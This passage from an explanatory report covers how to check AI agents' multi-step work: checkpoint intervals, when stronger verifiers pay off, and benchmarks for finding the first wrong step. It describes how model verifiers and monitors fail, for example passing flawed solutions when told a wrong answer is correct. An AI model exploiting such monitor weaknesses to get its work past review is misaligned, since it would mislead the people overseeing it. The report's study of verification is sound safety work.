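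Real verifiers also make mistakes, so combining quick and thorough checks can take less computation than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues work through an example with a chain of 1,020 steps and a 5% error rate. The quick check takes a fifth as much computation as a step, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The thorough check takes as much computation as two steps and makes no mistakes.

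| Policy | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Thorough check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step and a thorough check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

One quick check per step would not be enough by itself, because at least one error would get through in about 43% of runs. But it removes so many errors that the thorough check can run a tenth as often. The example assumes that the quick check's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is unlikely if both use the same model.

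Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. It performed chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied and added numbers and kept the last 16 digits of the result. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps, and 51 of 100 unchecked chains ended correctly, compared with a forecast of 45%. A check by the model itself took 0.87 times as much work as a step. With these values, the formula gives a best interval of 3.8 steps between checks.

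The researchers chose in advance to check every four steps, then compared this policy with others on 100 new chains. Of the policies that met their target of 90% success, it used the fewest steps, averaging 25.2 as forecast. Only one chain failed under it. In a separate test with a perfect verifier, they also correctly predicted the most efficient interval for each of three assumed levels of checking overhead.

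These results support the formula, but the test conditions were favourable. The program around the model combined each group of calculations into a single one without adding to the model's work, so the model could check four steps as easily as one. Few real tasks offer such a shortcut. The formula also assumes a constant error rate e, and although the actual rate varied sharply along the chain, the forecasts were still accurate.

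### Crashes and silent errors on supercomputers

Engineers derived the square-root rule for supercomputers, where a calculation may run for weeks on thousands of machines and any of them can crash. J. W. Young published a formula in 1974 for how often to save the state of such a calculation, and John Daly refined it in 2006. If saving takes time C and the average time between failures is F, the best interval is approximately

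√(2CF)

Here 1/e, the average number of steps between errors, takes the place of F. The factor of 2 appears because a crash is immediately apparent, so it destroys half an interval's work on average. A silent error stays hidden until the next check, so the system has to repeat the whole interval.

In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a team training a language model on 504 processors lost less time when it saved closer to the interval the rule recommends. A failure occurred every 56 hours on average, and saving the state took between 18 and 32 seconds. In the first two phases, the team saved about a third as often as recommended, and failures took up 2% to 3% of the time. In the last phase, it saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the recommended interval, and the total time lost fell to 1.82%, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

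Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that a system may save a state after a silent error has already corrupted it. Because storage is limited, the system may also have discarded its last sound state by the time anyone notices the error. For example, suppose a company keeps seven nightly backups and staff discover corrupted records after ten days on average. If the delays follow the exponential distribution that Aupy and colleagues use, no sound backup will remain in about half of the cases.

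Verifying the state immediately before saving it ensures that a sound copy always exists, provided the verifier catches any corruption. If the verifier passes a corrupted state, the system will return to that state after the next failure. When verifying takes more resources than saving, the system can save several unverified states for each verified one. It can instead verify several times between saves if saving takes more resources.

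### When to buy a stronger check

A developer often has to choose between a cheap check that misses many errors and an expensive one that misses few. In their simplified model of a chain with repair, Anand and Singh derive a rule for this choice. The stronger check is worth buying if

extra price ≤ λ × (1 − g) × m × (r₂ − r₁)

where λ is the loss from passing on a wrong state, g is the chance that the step introduces a fresh error, and m is the chance that the state it receives is already wrong. The weaker check catches a share r₁ of inherited errors and the stronger one a share r₂. The factor 1 − g appears because, in this model, a check can remove an inherited error but not one that the current step has just introduced.

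Suppose an automated test costs 2 cents and catches 60% of inherited errors, while a review by a second model costs 10 cents and catches 90%. Passing on a wrong state costs $50, and g is 1%. If 2% of incoming states are wrong, the review prevents 30 cents more loss than the test for an extra 8 cents, so it is worth buying. If only 0.2% are wrong, it prevents just 3 cents more, which is less than the added cost. As in the value formula, the choice depends on how often incoming states are wrong, and the break-even rate here is about 0.5%.

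The rule applies to a single check, with m held fixed. Using the stronger check at every step also means that fewer errors reach later steps, so the comparison must include this benefit. With the same prices, m settles at 1.7% with the test and 1.1% with the review. The review then saves 19 cents a step after subtracting its extra price, compared with the 17 cents the rule gives at m = 1.7%.

Anand and Singh also consider a cheap check that can fail without warning. An automated test may run on the same faulty server that misled the agent, whereas an independent reviewer would not. As evidence of a fault accumulates, the system should at some point switch from the test to the reviewer. Suppose the test catches 80% of errors when the server works and 20% when it does not, the reviewer always catches 85%, and a perfect check would save 25 cents a step by removing inherited errors. At the same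 prices as before, the system should switch when the chance of a fault reaches 45%.

When a cheap check fails, it is sometimes best not to check further, because the reviewer would cost more than it would save. This applies only where the loss is small enough to accept. In six simulated scenarios, choosing the check based on the evidence reduced the average cost in some cases and made no difference in others, such as when the warning signal carried no information.

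All of this evidence comes from simulations with invented prices and detection rates. The model also assumes that the choice of check does not affect later errors, but catching errors early is often the main reason to check. Developers can still use the rule to organise their own measurements.

### Where to place the checks

Evenly spaced checks are best only if every step is equally risky and equally easy to repeat. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a method for steps that differ in error rate, inspection time and the time needed to repeat them. A person does the checking.

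The method starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each earlier point, it considers every possible place for the next check. For each place, it adds the time to inspect the work there to the expected time to trace an error, redo the steps from that error onwards and complete the rest of the task. It then chooses the place with the lowest total. If the agent changes its plan, the system repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

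In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks placed by this method reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. When the researchers raised each step's accuracy, the method placed fewer checks, and at 99% it placed only the final one for a 16-step task. The researchers fixed the agents' errors and speed in advance, so the experiment tested the timing of checks under known error rates.

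The method minimises the user's time, so it gives a wrong payment and a wrong draft the same weight if they take equally long to redo. Actions that nobody can undo need a separate rule that requires a check beforehand. Even with recovery, the loss R from such an action is close to the full loss L, so detecting the error afterwards saves almost nothing.

An agent that makes an error in one step in 1,000 is about to send a payment, 50 steps after its last check. There is a 4.9% chance that it has made an error since then. At 10 cents a step, a check that takes four steps costs 40 cents. If the check catches 90% of errors, it is worth running before any irreversible action that would lose more than about $9 if the state were wrong. For a $5,000 payment, it prevents an average loss of about $220.

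If eight steps in 1,000 are irreversible, as the Anthropic data suggest, the extra checks would add only 3.2% to the total work. Recognising irreversible actions is harder, because a command that looks routine, such as sending a test message, may reach real customers. The check must also cover the proposed action, since an agent with a correct record of the refund can still enter the wrong account number.

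Saving the state delays work less at some moments than at others, so the time between saves can vary too. *Belayer* (2026) describes an agent-training system that saves the state of each agent's environment while the agent waits for the language model to reply. The system saves when the expected time to redo lost work is longer than the delay that saving would add beyond the wait. A good time to save is therefore when an agent has just finished a long download and is waiting for a reply.

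### Whether better models remove the need for checks

The tasks that leading models can complete have grown from minutes to many hours long, by METR's estimates. For a fixed task, this improvement is a good reason to check less. In this section's first example, a tenfold fall in the error rate reduces the monitor's value from $128 to $2 a run, and a further tenfold fall makes the monitor cost more than it saves.

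The best checking interval grows more slowly than the error rate falls, because it is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of that rate. If the rate per step falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the interval rises from 61 steps to about 630 and the overhead falls from 13% to 1.3%. At the lower rate, a single check at the end of a 1,000-step run is almost as good, with an overhead of 1.4%.

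However, users tend to give better models longer tasks and wider permissions. Longer runs can cancel out a lower error rate per step. If the agent can also spend ten times as much money, L rises and monitoring becomes more valuable.

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more accurate models are also more reliable. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24.

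The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model checked for violations of rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The researchers used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

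The measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. Each task's score for outcome consistency is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving every task would score 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs, chance agreement would raise its average score to about 0.23, so scores in this range may reflect very little real consistency.

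Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The individual measures differed:

| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Agreement between stated confidence and success | Clear improvement |
| Violations of safety rules | Much less frequent |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement |
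| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Better on τ-bench, but no clear improvement on GAIA |
| Success after rewording of the instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Success despite tool failures or changed formats | High for most models |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation on τ-bench.

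These findings support monitoring less strongly than the headline suggests. The overall reliability score excludes safety, which improved markedly and bears most directly on costly errors. The score is also meant to exclude accuracy. If a model's failure rate falls from 40% to 10%, it makes a quarter as many errors, even if the remaining ones are just as unpredictable. The value of monitoring depends on the number of costly errors, which the score does not measure.

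The score is more useful for judging how well people can target protection. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, a developer can keep it away from those tasks, but if it fails on different tasks each time and is as confident when wrong as when right, the developer has to check everything. The lack of progress in making failures predictable and confidence informative means that developers have to do more checking for a given number of errors.

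The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It also sets the models' randomness to zero where possible, which may make them look more consistent than they are in use. The study predates GPT-6 Astra.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep moving to harder ones. Zhao and colleagues offer some support with tests that linked 16 mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next. GPT-6 Astra solved 65 of 70 such chains in a single call, and all 70 when it worked one problem at a time and checked each answer. The checked method used about 2.5 times as much input text. The five-chain difference could be due to chance, and solving the problems separately may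 have helped as much as the checks.

### When to spend the money on something else

The table extends the earlier example to compare a monitor with other ways to reduce the same loss. It assumes a costly error in 1 run in 1,000 and uses invented prices for the alternatives. In the narrower task, the agent prepares the risky action and a staff member carries it out.

| Option | Added cost per run | Chance of a costly error | Average loss | Total |
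|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Monitor | $12 | 1 in 1,000 | $60 | $72 |
| Better model | $15 | 1 in 5,000 | $40 | $55 |
| Better model and monitor | $27 | 1 in 5,000 | $12 | $39 |
| Narrower task | $20 | 1 in 20,000 | $10 | $30 |
| Narrower task and monitor | $32 | 1 in 20,000 | $3 | $35 |

The monitor is still worth adding with the better model, but not with the narrower task, because too few errors remain for it to catch. Protections that prevent the same loss reduce each other's value, so a developer should compare combinations instead of approving each one separately.

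Suppose the agent saves $50 a run compared with having a person do the work, after allowing for the person's own errors. The monitor prevents $128 of net loss per run, but an agent protected only by the monitor loses $22 a run. If neither the better model nor the narrower task is available, the company should not automate the work.

A better model is the best option when it reduces the error that causes the loss and also makes the agent more useful. Higher benchmark scores don't show that this error is rarer, so the developer has to estimate p again for the new model. Narrowing the task works best when the danger comes from a few identifiable actions or kinds of input. The restriction is also easier to verify than a detection rate, because a tester can directly confirm, for example, that an account lacks permission to delete a database.

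A company can also keep a person in charge and use the agent as an assistant. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. This works only if the person can recognise the failures. Zhou and colleagues asked eight people to supervise existing agents. In 5 of 40 trials, the participants failed to identify an error that was present. In three of those trials, they could see that the result was wrong but could not find the step where it first went wrong.

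## Finding the wrong step

The formulas for choosing a checking interval treat the quality of the check as fixed, but a developer has to choose the verifier. A verifier that can recognise a failed run may not find the step that caused the failure. Finding that step matters because a system that returns to a state saved after the mistake will repeat its consequences.

Machine-written mathematics is a useful case because each line depends on earlier ones. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, use a problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The numerator is 14, but a model might write the following:

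| Step | Claim | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | None |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | None |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | The model miscopied 2/5 |
| 4 | 5x = 9x − 20 | Step 3 would give 9x − 21 |
| 5 | x = 5 | This follows from step 4, but step 4 is wrong |

You et al. call step 3 ungrounded, step 4 invalid and step 5 a propagated error. A verifier that checks step 5 only against step 4 will accept step 5.

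### Formal proofs

The strictest verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs. Lean breaks a proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. Lean would reject step 4 because the algebra is wrong. It would also reject step 3, provided the formal version of the problem contained the correct ratio.

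If whoever translated the problem into Lean had miscopied the ratio as 3/5, Lean would accept a correct proof that x = 21/4, but the proof would solve a different problem. A formal check establishes that a proof supports the statement as written, and somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem.

A translation mistake can even make a statement trivially true. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a refund never exceeds the fare, and writes this as fare − refund ≥ 0. When both amounts are natural numbers, Lean defines the difference as 0 whenever ordinary subtraction would give a negative result. With a fare of $240 and a refund of $500, the difference is 0 and the statement is true. Lean would accept the proof for a refund of any size. Writing refund ≤ fare avoids the problem.

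In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician doesn't need to check every inference, but does need to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the theorem in the manuscript. The mathematician should also look for extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and for placeholders that stand in for missing arguments. If there is no formal proof, a person or another model has to check the reasoning line by line.

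### Tests that a program can run

Little of agents' work has a formal specification, but a program can often test the result. Putting x = 5 into x/(3x − 7) gives 5/8 instead of 2/5, so the answer above is wrong. This test is quick and reliable, but it doesn't show which step caused the error. Tests also cover only what the tester thought to require. For example, a test that counts customer records before and after a database migration would miss dates with the day and month swapped.

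If the system has saved its earlier states, a test can also find the wrong step. Suppose a program passed its tests before an agent made 64 edits, and now fails them. The developer runs the tests on the version after edit 32. If they fail, the fault came from one of the first 32 edits; otherwise it came from a later one. Halving the range each time identifies the edit in six runs. This binary search requires a reliable test and a fault that stays visible once it appears.

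Replacing the test with a fallible judge makes the search much less reliable. If each of the six judgements is right 80% of the time, all six will be right only 26% of the time. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* that, on a benchmark of agent errors, GPT-4.1 found the earliest wrong step in 28% of cases when asked directly and in 19% when it used binary search.

### Models that read each step

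When no program can check whether a step is correct, a developer can prompt a second language model to identify the first wrong step in the run. This method needs no training data, works on any subject and can produce an explanation that a person can check. But the second model can be wrong, and it may make the same errors as the model it checks.

Another option is a process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps. The name includes "reward" because the scores also serve as feedback for training language models. Training a process reward model requires many solutions with a label for each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to obtain these labels. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged each step until they reached the first error. The Math-Shepherd method instead has a model write several continuations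 from each step and checks whether they reach the known answer.

If most continuations from step 2 of the fraction problem reach 14 and none from step 3 do, Math-Shepherd labels step 3 as wrong. This takes far less human work, but the labels are less accurate. A capable model might notice the miscopied ratio and correct it, and step 3 would then be labeled as correct. On a very hard problem, every continuation from a correct step might fail, and that step would be labeled as wrong.

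For each labelled step, the network estimates the probability q that the reasoning is valid up to that point. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty

−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

where y is 1 if the reasoning is valid and 0 if it isn't. If the reasoning is wrong, a score of 0.9 has a penalty of 2.3 and a score of 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.1.

This method scores each step separately and makes no explicit allowance for a model that corrects itself. Gan and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate two probabilities for each step: the chance b that it breaks valid reasoning, and the chance r that it repairs faulty reasoning. If the reasoning was valid with probability G before the step, the probability afterwards is

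G(1 − b) + (1 − G)r

Suppose G is 0.95. A step with b = 0.6 and r = 0.1 lowers it to 0.39, and a correction with b = 0.02 and r = 0.7 then raises it to 0.81. This resembles the earlier model of a chain with repair, except that the probabilities differ from step to step. Because the steps are linked, the network can also learn from solutions where only the final answer is labeled.

In beam search, which extends the highest-scoring partial solutions, the new scores gave an average improvement of 5.6% over an established process reward model. This shows that the scores help a model reach better answers, but not how often they identify the first error.

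### Scoring verifiers on the first error

ProcessBench, a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, measures this directly. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that it had none, and a verifier has to give the same verdict. If A is its accuracy on flawed solutions and B its accuracy on sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2AB/(A + B)

This score differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall, and it is low when a verifier does well on only one of the two groups. A verifier that never reports an error has A = 0% and B = 100%, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, on olympiad problems, correctly classified 97.3% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones, for a score of 32.5.

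In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results carry over to other subjects. They collected 3,595 solutions in nine fields, four scientific and five involving types of logical reasoning, and had at least three people look for the first error in each solution. They tested 13 process reward models and 11 general language models using ProcessBench's scoring method. The table shows some of the results. The first three models listed wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

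| Verifier | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Average of nine other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 34.1 |

The last two are process reward models. VersaPRM's training covered subjects other than mathematics, and its performance dropped much less outside mathematics than the larger Qwen model's did. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest ProcessBench score in this study, but Zhang and colleagues list a score of 87.9 for o1-mini, a much older OpenAI model. Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra.

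The two kinds of verifier also made different mistakes. On flawed solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time on average, and flagged an earlier, correct step 23% of the time. For the four best general models, the figures were 27% and 29%. The process reward models missed 67% of errors that came from false background knowledge, such as a wrong fact about biology. So a developer who needs to check medical or scientific work can't rely on a verifier's score on math problems.

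### Finding errors in agents' runs

An agent's step can be harder to judge than a line of algebra. For example, a search that finds nothing may be a mistake or a sensible attempt. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The agents answered questions, searched the web, used software tools and served simulated customers. After an error, the labelers also marked every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the error or moved to an unrelated part of the task.

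The strongest of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The labelling rule helps to explain the gap, because it also counts steps spoiled by an earlier error as wrong. If an error at step 3 spoils the rest of a ten-step run and a verifier marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong, it labels eight of the ten steps correctly but misses the first error. The 65.8% includes error-free runs that the model recognised as such, so it may overstate how often the model finds the first error in runs that contain one.

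The human labels are also uncertain. Two annotators who had seen labels suggested by three language models agreed on 89.1% of steps before discussing their differences. A separate group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

The models labelled too many steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral ones. In question answering and web research, the first error often came at step 1, frequently because of a badly formatted tool call, which an ordinary program could detect. In customer service, it tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request.

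### Why the visible error is often not the original one

Suppose the agent that migrates customer records reads 03/04 as 4 March at step 2, when the company meant 3 April. The reading is plausible, and nothing contradicts it until step 40, when a booking appears to end before it begins. A verifier that checks the steps in order will first flag an error at step 40. If the agent then corrects only that booking, thousands of other dates will remain wrong.

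Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method called PRO to trace such an error to its origin. It uses a language model in five stages:

1. For each step, ask whether the problem and the earlier steps support it, and whether it is a valid basis for the next step.
2. Where a step has support but does not fit the next one, split the two into smaller steps and check them again.
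3. Take the earliest inconsistency that remains, and propose up to five steps that could have caused it.
4. Rewrite each of these steps and check whether the inconsistency disappears.
5. Choose the most likely origin from the order of the candidates and the effect of each rewrite.

In the migration, a misread date format at step 2 would explain the contradiction at step 40 better than a mistake in a single booking would, and reading the dates in a different format would remove it.

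On 400 solutions to school arithmetic problems, the method did only slightly better than GoV, which checks forwards. Across four language models, the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error was 0 to 5.8 percentage points higher. The gain was largest with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but with that model it also wrongly rejected 9.3% of sound solutions, compared with 2.6% for GoV, so its F1 score was only about one point higher.

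PRO's advantage over GoV was larger where errors could spread further. In an artificial addition task, PRO scored slightly below GoV on the smallest problems and about ten points above it on the largest (56.5 against 46.6). On medical reasoning with inserted errors, PRO's rate of locating errors was about 11 points higher on average, but its rate of accepting sound solutions was about 8 points lower. It still found the first error in only 27% to 42% of the flawed solutions.

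Zhang and colleagues also found that seeing later steps helps a verifier find the first error. Without them, their verifier located the first error in 49.2% of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6%. With them, it chose the wrong step in 15.7%, largely because it no longer flagged useful detours as errors.

A developer deciding how far to roll back a failed run can examine the steps that came after the error. A verifier that decides whether to allow an agent's payment has only the steps leading up to it. A benchmark result that relies on the complete run may therefore overstate how well the same verifier would work as a live monitor.

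### Judging each step from verified premises

The method that You and colleagues propose, ARES, keeps wrong steps from supporting later ones. It starts with the facts in the problem, each with a probability of being true, and uses a language model to estimate how likely a set of claims is to support another claim. The procedure is as follows:

1. Select facts at random, each with its own probability.
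2. Estimate the probability that the selected claims support the next step.
3. Add the step to the selected claims with that probability, and continue to the end of the chain.
4. Repeat the procedure many times, and average the estimates for each step.

In the fraction problem, the given facts do not support the ratio 3/5, so step 3 is missing from most repetitions. Step 4 then has little support and is usually missing too, which leaves nothing to support x = 5. All three wrong steps receive low scores, and the first of them is taken as the source of the error.

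For a chain of m steps, You and colleagues prove that every score will be within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of repetitions is at least

N = ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²)

A 50-step chain needs 381 repetitions for scores accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is about 19,000 judgements, although a program could reuse the answer when the same premises recur. The guarantee covers only random variation between repetitions. If the language model wrongly judges that step 4 follows from step 3, more repetitions will make the score more precise but won't correct the error.

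Scores can also fall along a chain with no errors. If each step depends on the one before it and gets 0.95 when that step is present and 0 when it isn't, the tenth step's overall score is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A fixed threshold could then reject correct steps just because they come late.

ARES did best on long artificial chains, for which it seems most suited. The researchers removed a rule that each chain needed, so one wrong step made every later step wrong. ARES reached an F1 of 90.3% on these chains, 27.6 points higher than existing methods. (This F1 measure differs from the one ProcessBench uses.) On PRMBench, a set of shorter mathematical solutions, ARES scored 64.0% with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as the 64.3% from a single request to judge the whole solution. With Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 63.6%, below the single request's 67.5%. On their blog, DebugML, the researchers attribute the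 narrow gap on PRMBench to its chains having only about ten claims, few of which depend on several premises. The thousands of extra judgements would be hard to justify for chains of that length.

### When the verifier knows the answer

Benchmarks usually include correct answers, and researchers often give them to the verifier. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps the verifier check the reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 difficult physics questions. Language models looked for the first false step in all 237 solutions, physicists did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

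Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then acted as verifiers. Giving them the right answer raised their balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. The share flagged rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with a wrong answer, where a verifier could compare the two answers. It fell by 8 points for solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, though that difference could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 89%.

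Locating an error was much harder than detecting that there was one. On average, the verifiers identified the exact step in 26% of flawed solutions when they didn't have the answer and in 38% when they did. Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because when the physicists and the language models both identified a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed the answer presented as correct. When told that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, seven of the verifiers flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a verifier had previously identified the exact wrong step without seeing an answer. When told the wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 55% of those cases.

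Conversely, when the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct, the share of sound solutions that the verifiers flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the verifiers marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong. Strong models were also affected. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate verifier when given no answer, flagged 83% of flawed solutions in that condition but only 19% when told that a wrong answer was correct.

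The finding about right answers with faulty reasoning rests on 24 solutions, and most of the errors in them did not affect the conclusion. The second experiment gives stronger evidence because it compares verdicts on identical text. Developers should measure a verifier without giving it the answer, since the answer is rarely available in deployment. They should also be cautious about telling a reviewer that a run has passed its tests. This study did not include that message, but it could reduce scrutiny in the same way as a false answer.

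### Signals inside the network

A verifier can also examine the computation that produced a step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a method that replaces parts of the network with transcoders, simpler components that express the network's activity as a small number of active features. A feature is a pattern of activity that may correspond to a recognisable idea, such as subtraction. For each reasoning step, the method traces the strongest connections backwards from the network's scores for the next token, producing a graph that links the input words, the features and the output.

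For the wrong line 5x = 9x − 20, such a graph could show which words and features contributed most to the number 20. If wrong steps tend to produce different patterns from right ones, a verifier can learn to recognise them. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds similar graphs for whole sentences and looks for differences between the computation and the written reasoning.

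These methods need the model's weights and transcoders for that network, and the transcoders only approximate the network's behaviour. An error caused by a false belief may be especially hard to detect this way, because the network could process the false belief in much the same way as a true one.

### Models that check their own work

The easiest verifier to add is the model itself, instructed to review what it has written. Many models already do this without being asked. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) examined four models on four sets of mathematics problems and found that their reasoning frequently included remarks such as "let me reconsider". Such a remark shows that the model has returned to an earlier step, but the model can make the same mistake again when it rechecks.

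Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a correct answer. *ReFlect* (2026) tested a system that adds checking and correction to a language model. Telling a model with 70 billion weights what was wrong with its reasoning did not enable it to find the right answer. The paper reports an "FP rate", presumably the false-positive rate, of 76% to 98% for every kind of check, including running code and asking a different model. The rate was in the same range when the check had access to the correct answers, and such a check should not accept a wrong one. The rate therefore probably reflects failed corrections as well as failed detection, and does not show that models accept at least 76% of their own wrong answers.

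Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better, but its results on linked mathematics problems did not isolate the effect of self-checking.

A developer can strengthen self-checking by having the model write a test instead of giving an opinion. In the fraction problem, a model that substitutes 5 into the original fraction gets 5/8, and a program can confirm that this differs from 2/5. The model still has to find the miscopied ratio at step 3, so the developer should measure its error detection and correction rates separately.

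## Calibrating confidence and setting alarms

Most verifiers produce a score, such as 0.8 for a step that is probably right. Before using these scores to stop an agent, a developer needs to know how often steps with a given score are right, and how low a score should be before the system acts.

### Measuring calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the steps it rates at 80% are correct. Suppose a verifier rates ten steps as follows:

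| Confidence | Steps | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of steps. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Real scores take many values, so an analyst first groups them into ranges called bins.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one:

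(1/n) × the sum of (c − y)² over n steps

A correct step rated 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten steps add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower values are better for both measures.

Calibration differs from the ability to rank correct steps above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the original scores with two alternatives for the same ten steps.

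| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every step | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Changing the two scores to 80% and 40% corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. Scoring every step at 60%, the overall share of correct steps, also gives an ECE of zero, but identical scores can't be used to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

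A verifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and a low Brier score without detecting any errors, which matters most when errors are rare. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a verifier that gives every step a 99.9% chance of being correct has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.001, yet it never identifies an error.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which can change which method appears best. Small samples also distort the ECE. With five steps rated at 90%, the share correct can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a calibrated verifier will show a gap of at least 10 points.

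### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Suppose a verifier rates each of 20 steps as 99% likely to be correct, its ratings are calibrated, and any error spoils the run. If errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. If two errors never occur in the same run, 20% of runs contain one and 80% succeed. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% succeed. The step ratings are equally accurate in all three cases. With 100 steps, the same ratings would be consistent with any success rate from 0% to 99%.

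Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for steps and runs. A step's confidence is calibrated if, among steps rated p, a fraction p are correct. An estimate of a run's chance of success is calibrated if, among runs given the estimate r after step t, a fraction r eventually succeed. This must hold separately for each step t, counting only runs that reach it. Otherwise, overconfidence late in a run could cancel out underconfidence early on.

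Their first proposition is that multiplying calibrated ratings for each step does not always give a calibrated rating for the whole run. The proof uses two steps that depend on the same coin flip, each with a calibrated rating of 50%. If both steps succeed only on heads, the run succeeds half the time, but the product of the ratings is 25%. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

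Their second proposition measures the error in multiplying average success rates. Let p_k be the share of all runs in which step k is right, q_k the share among runs with no earlier error, and R_(k−1) the chance that a run has no error before step k. Then

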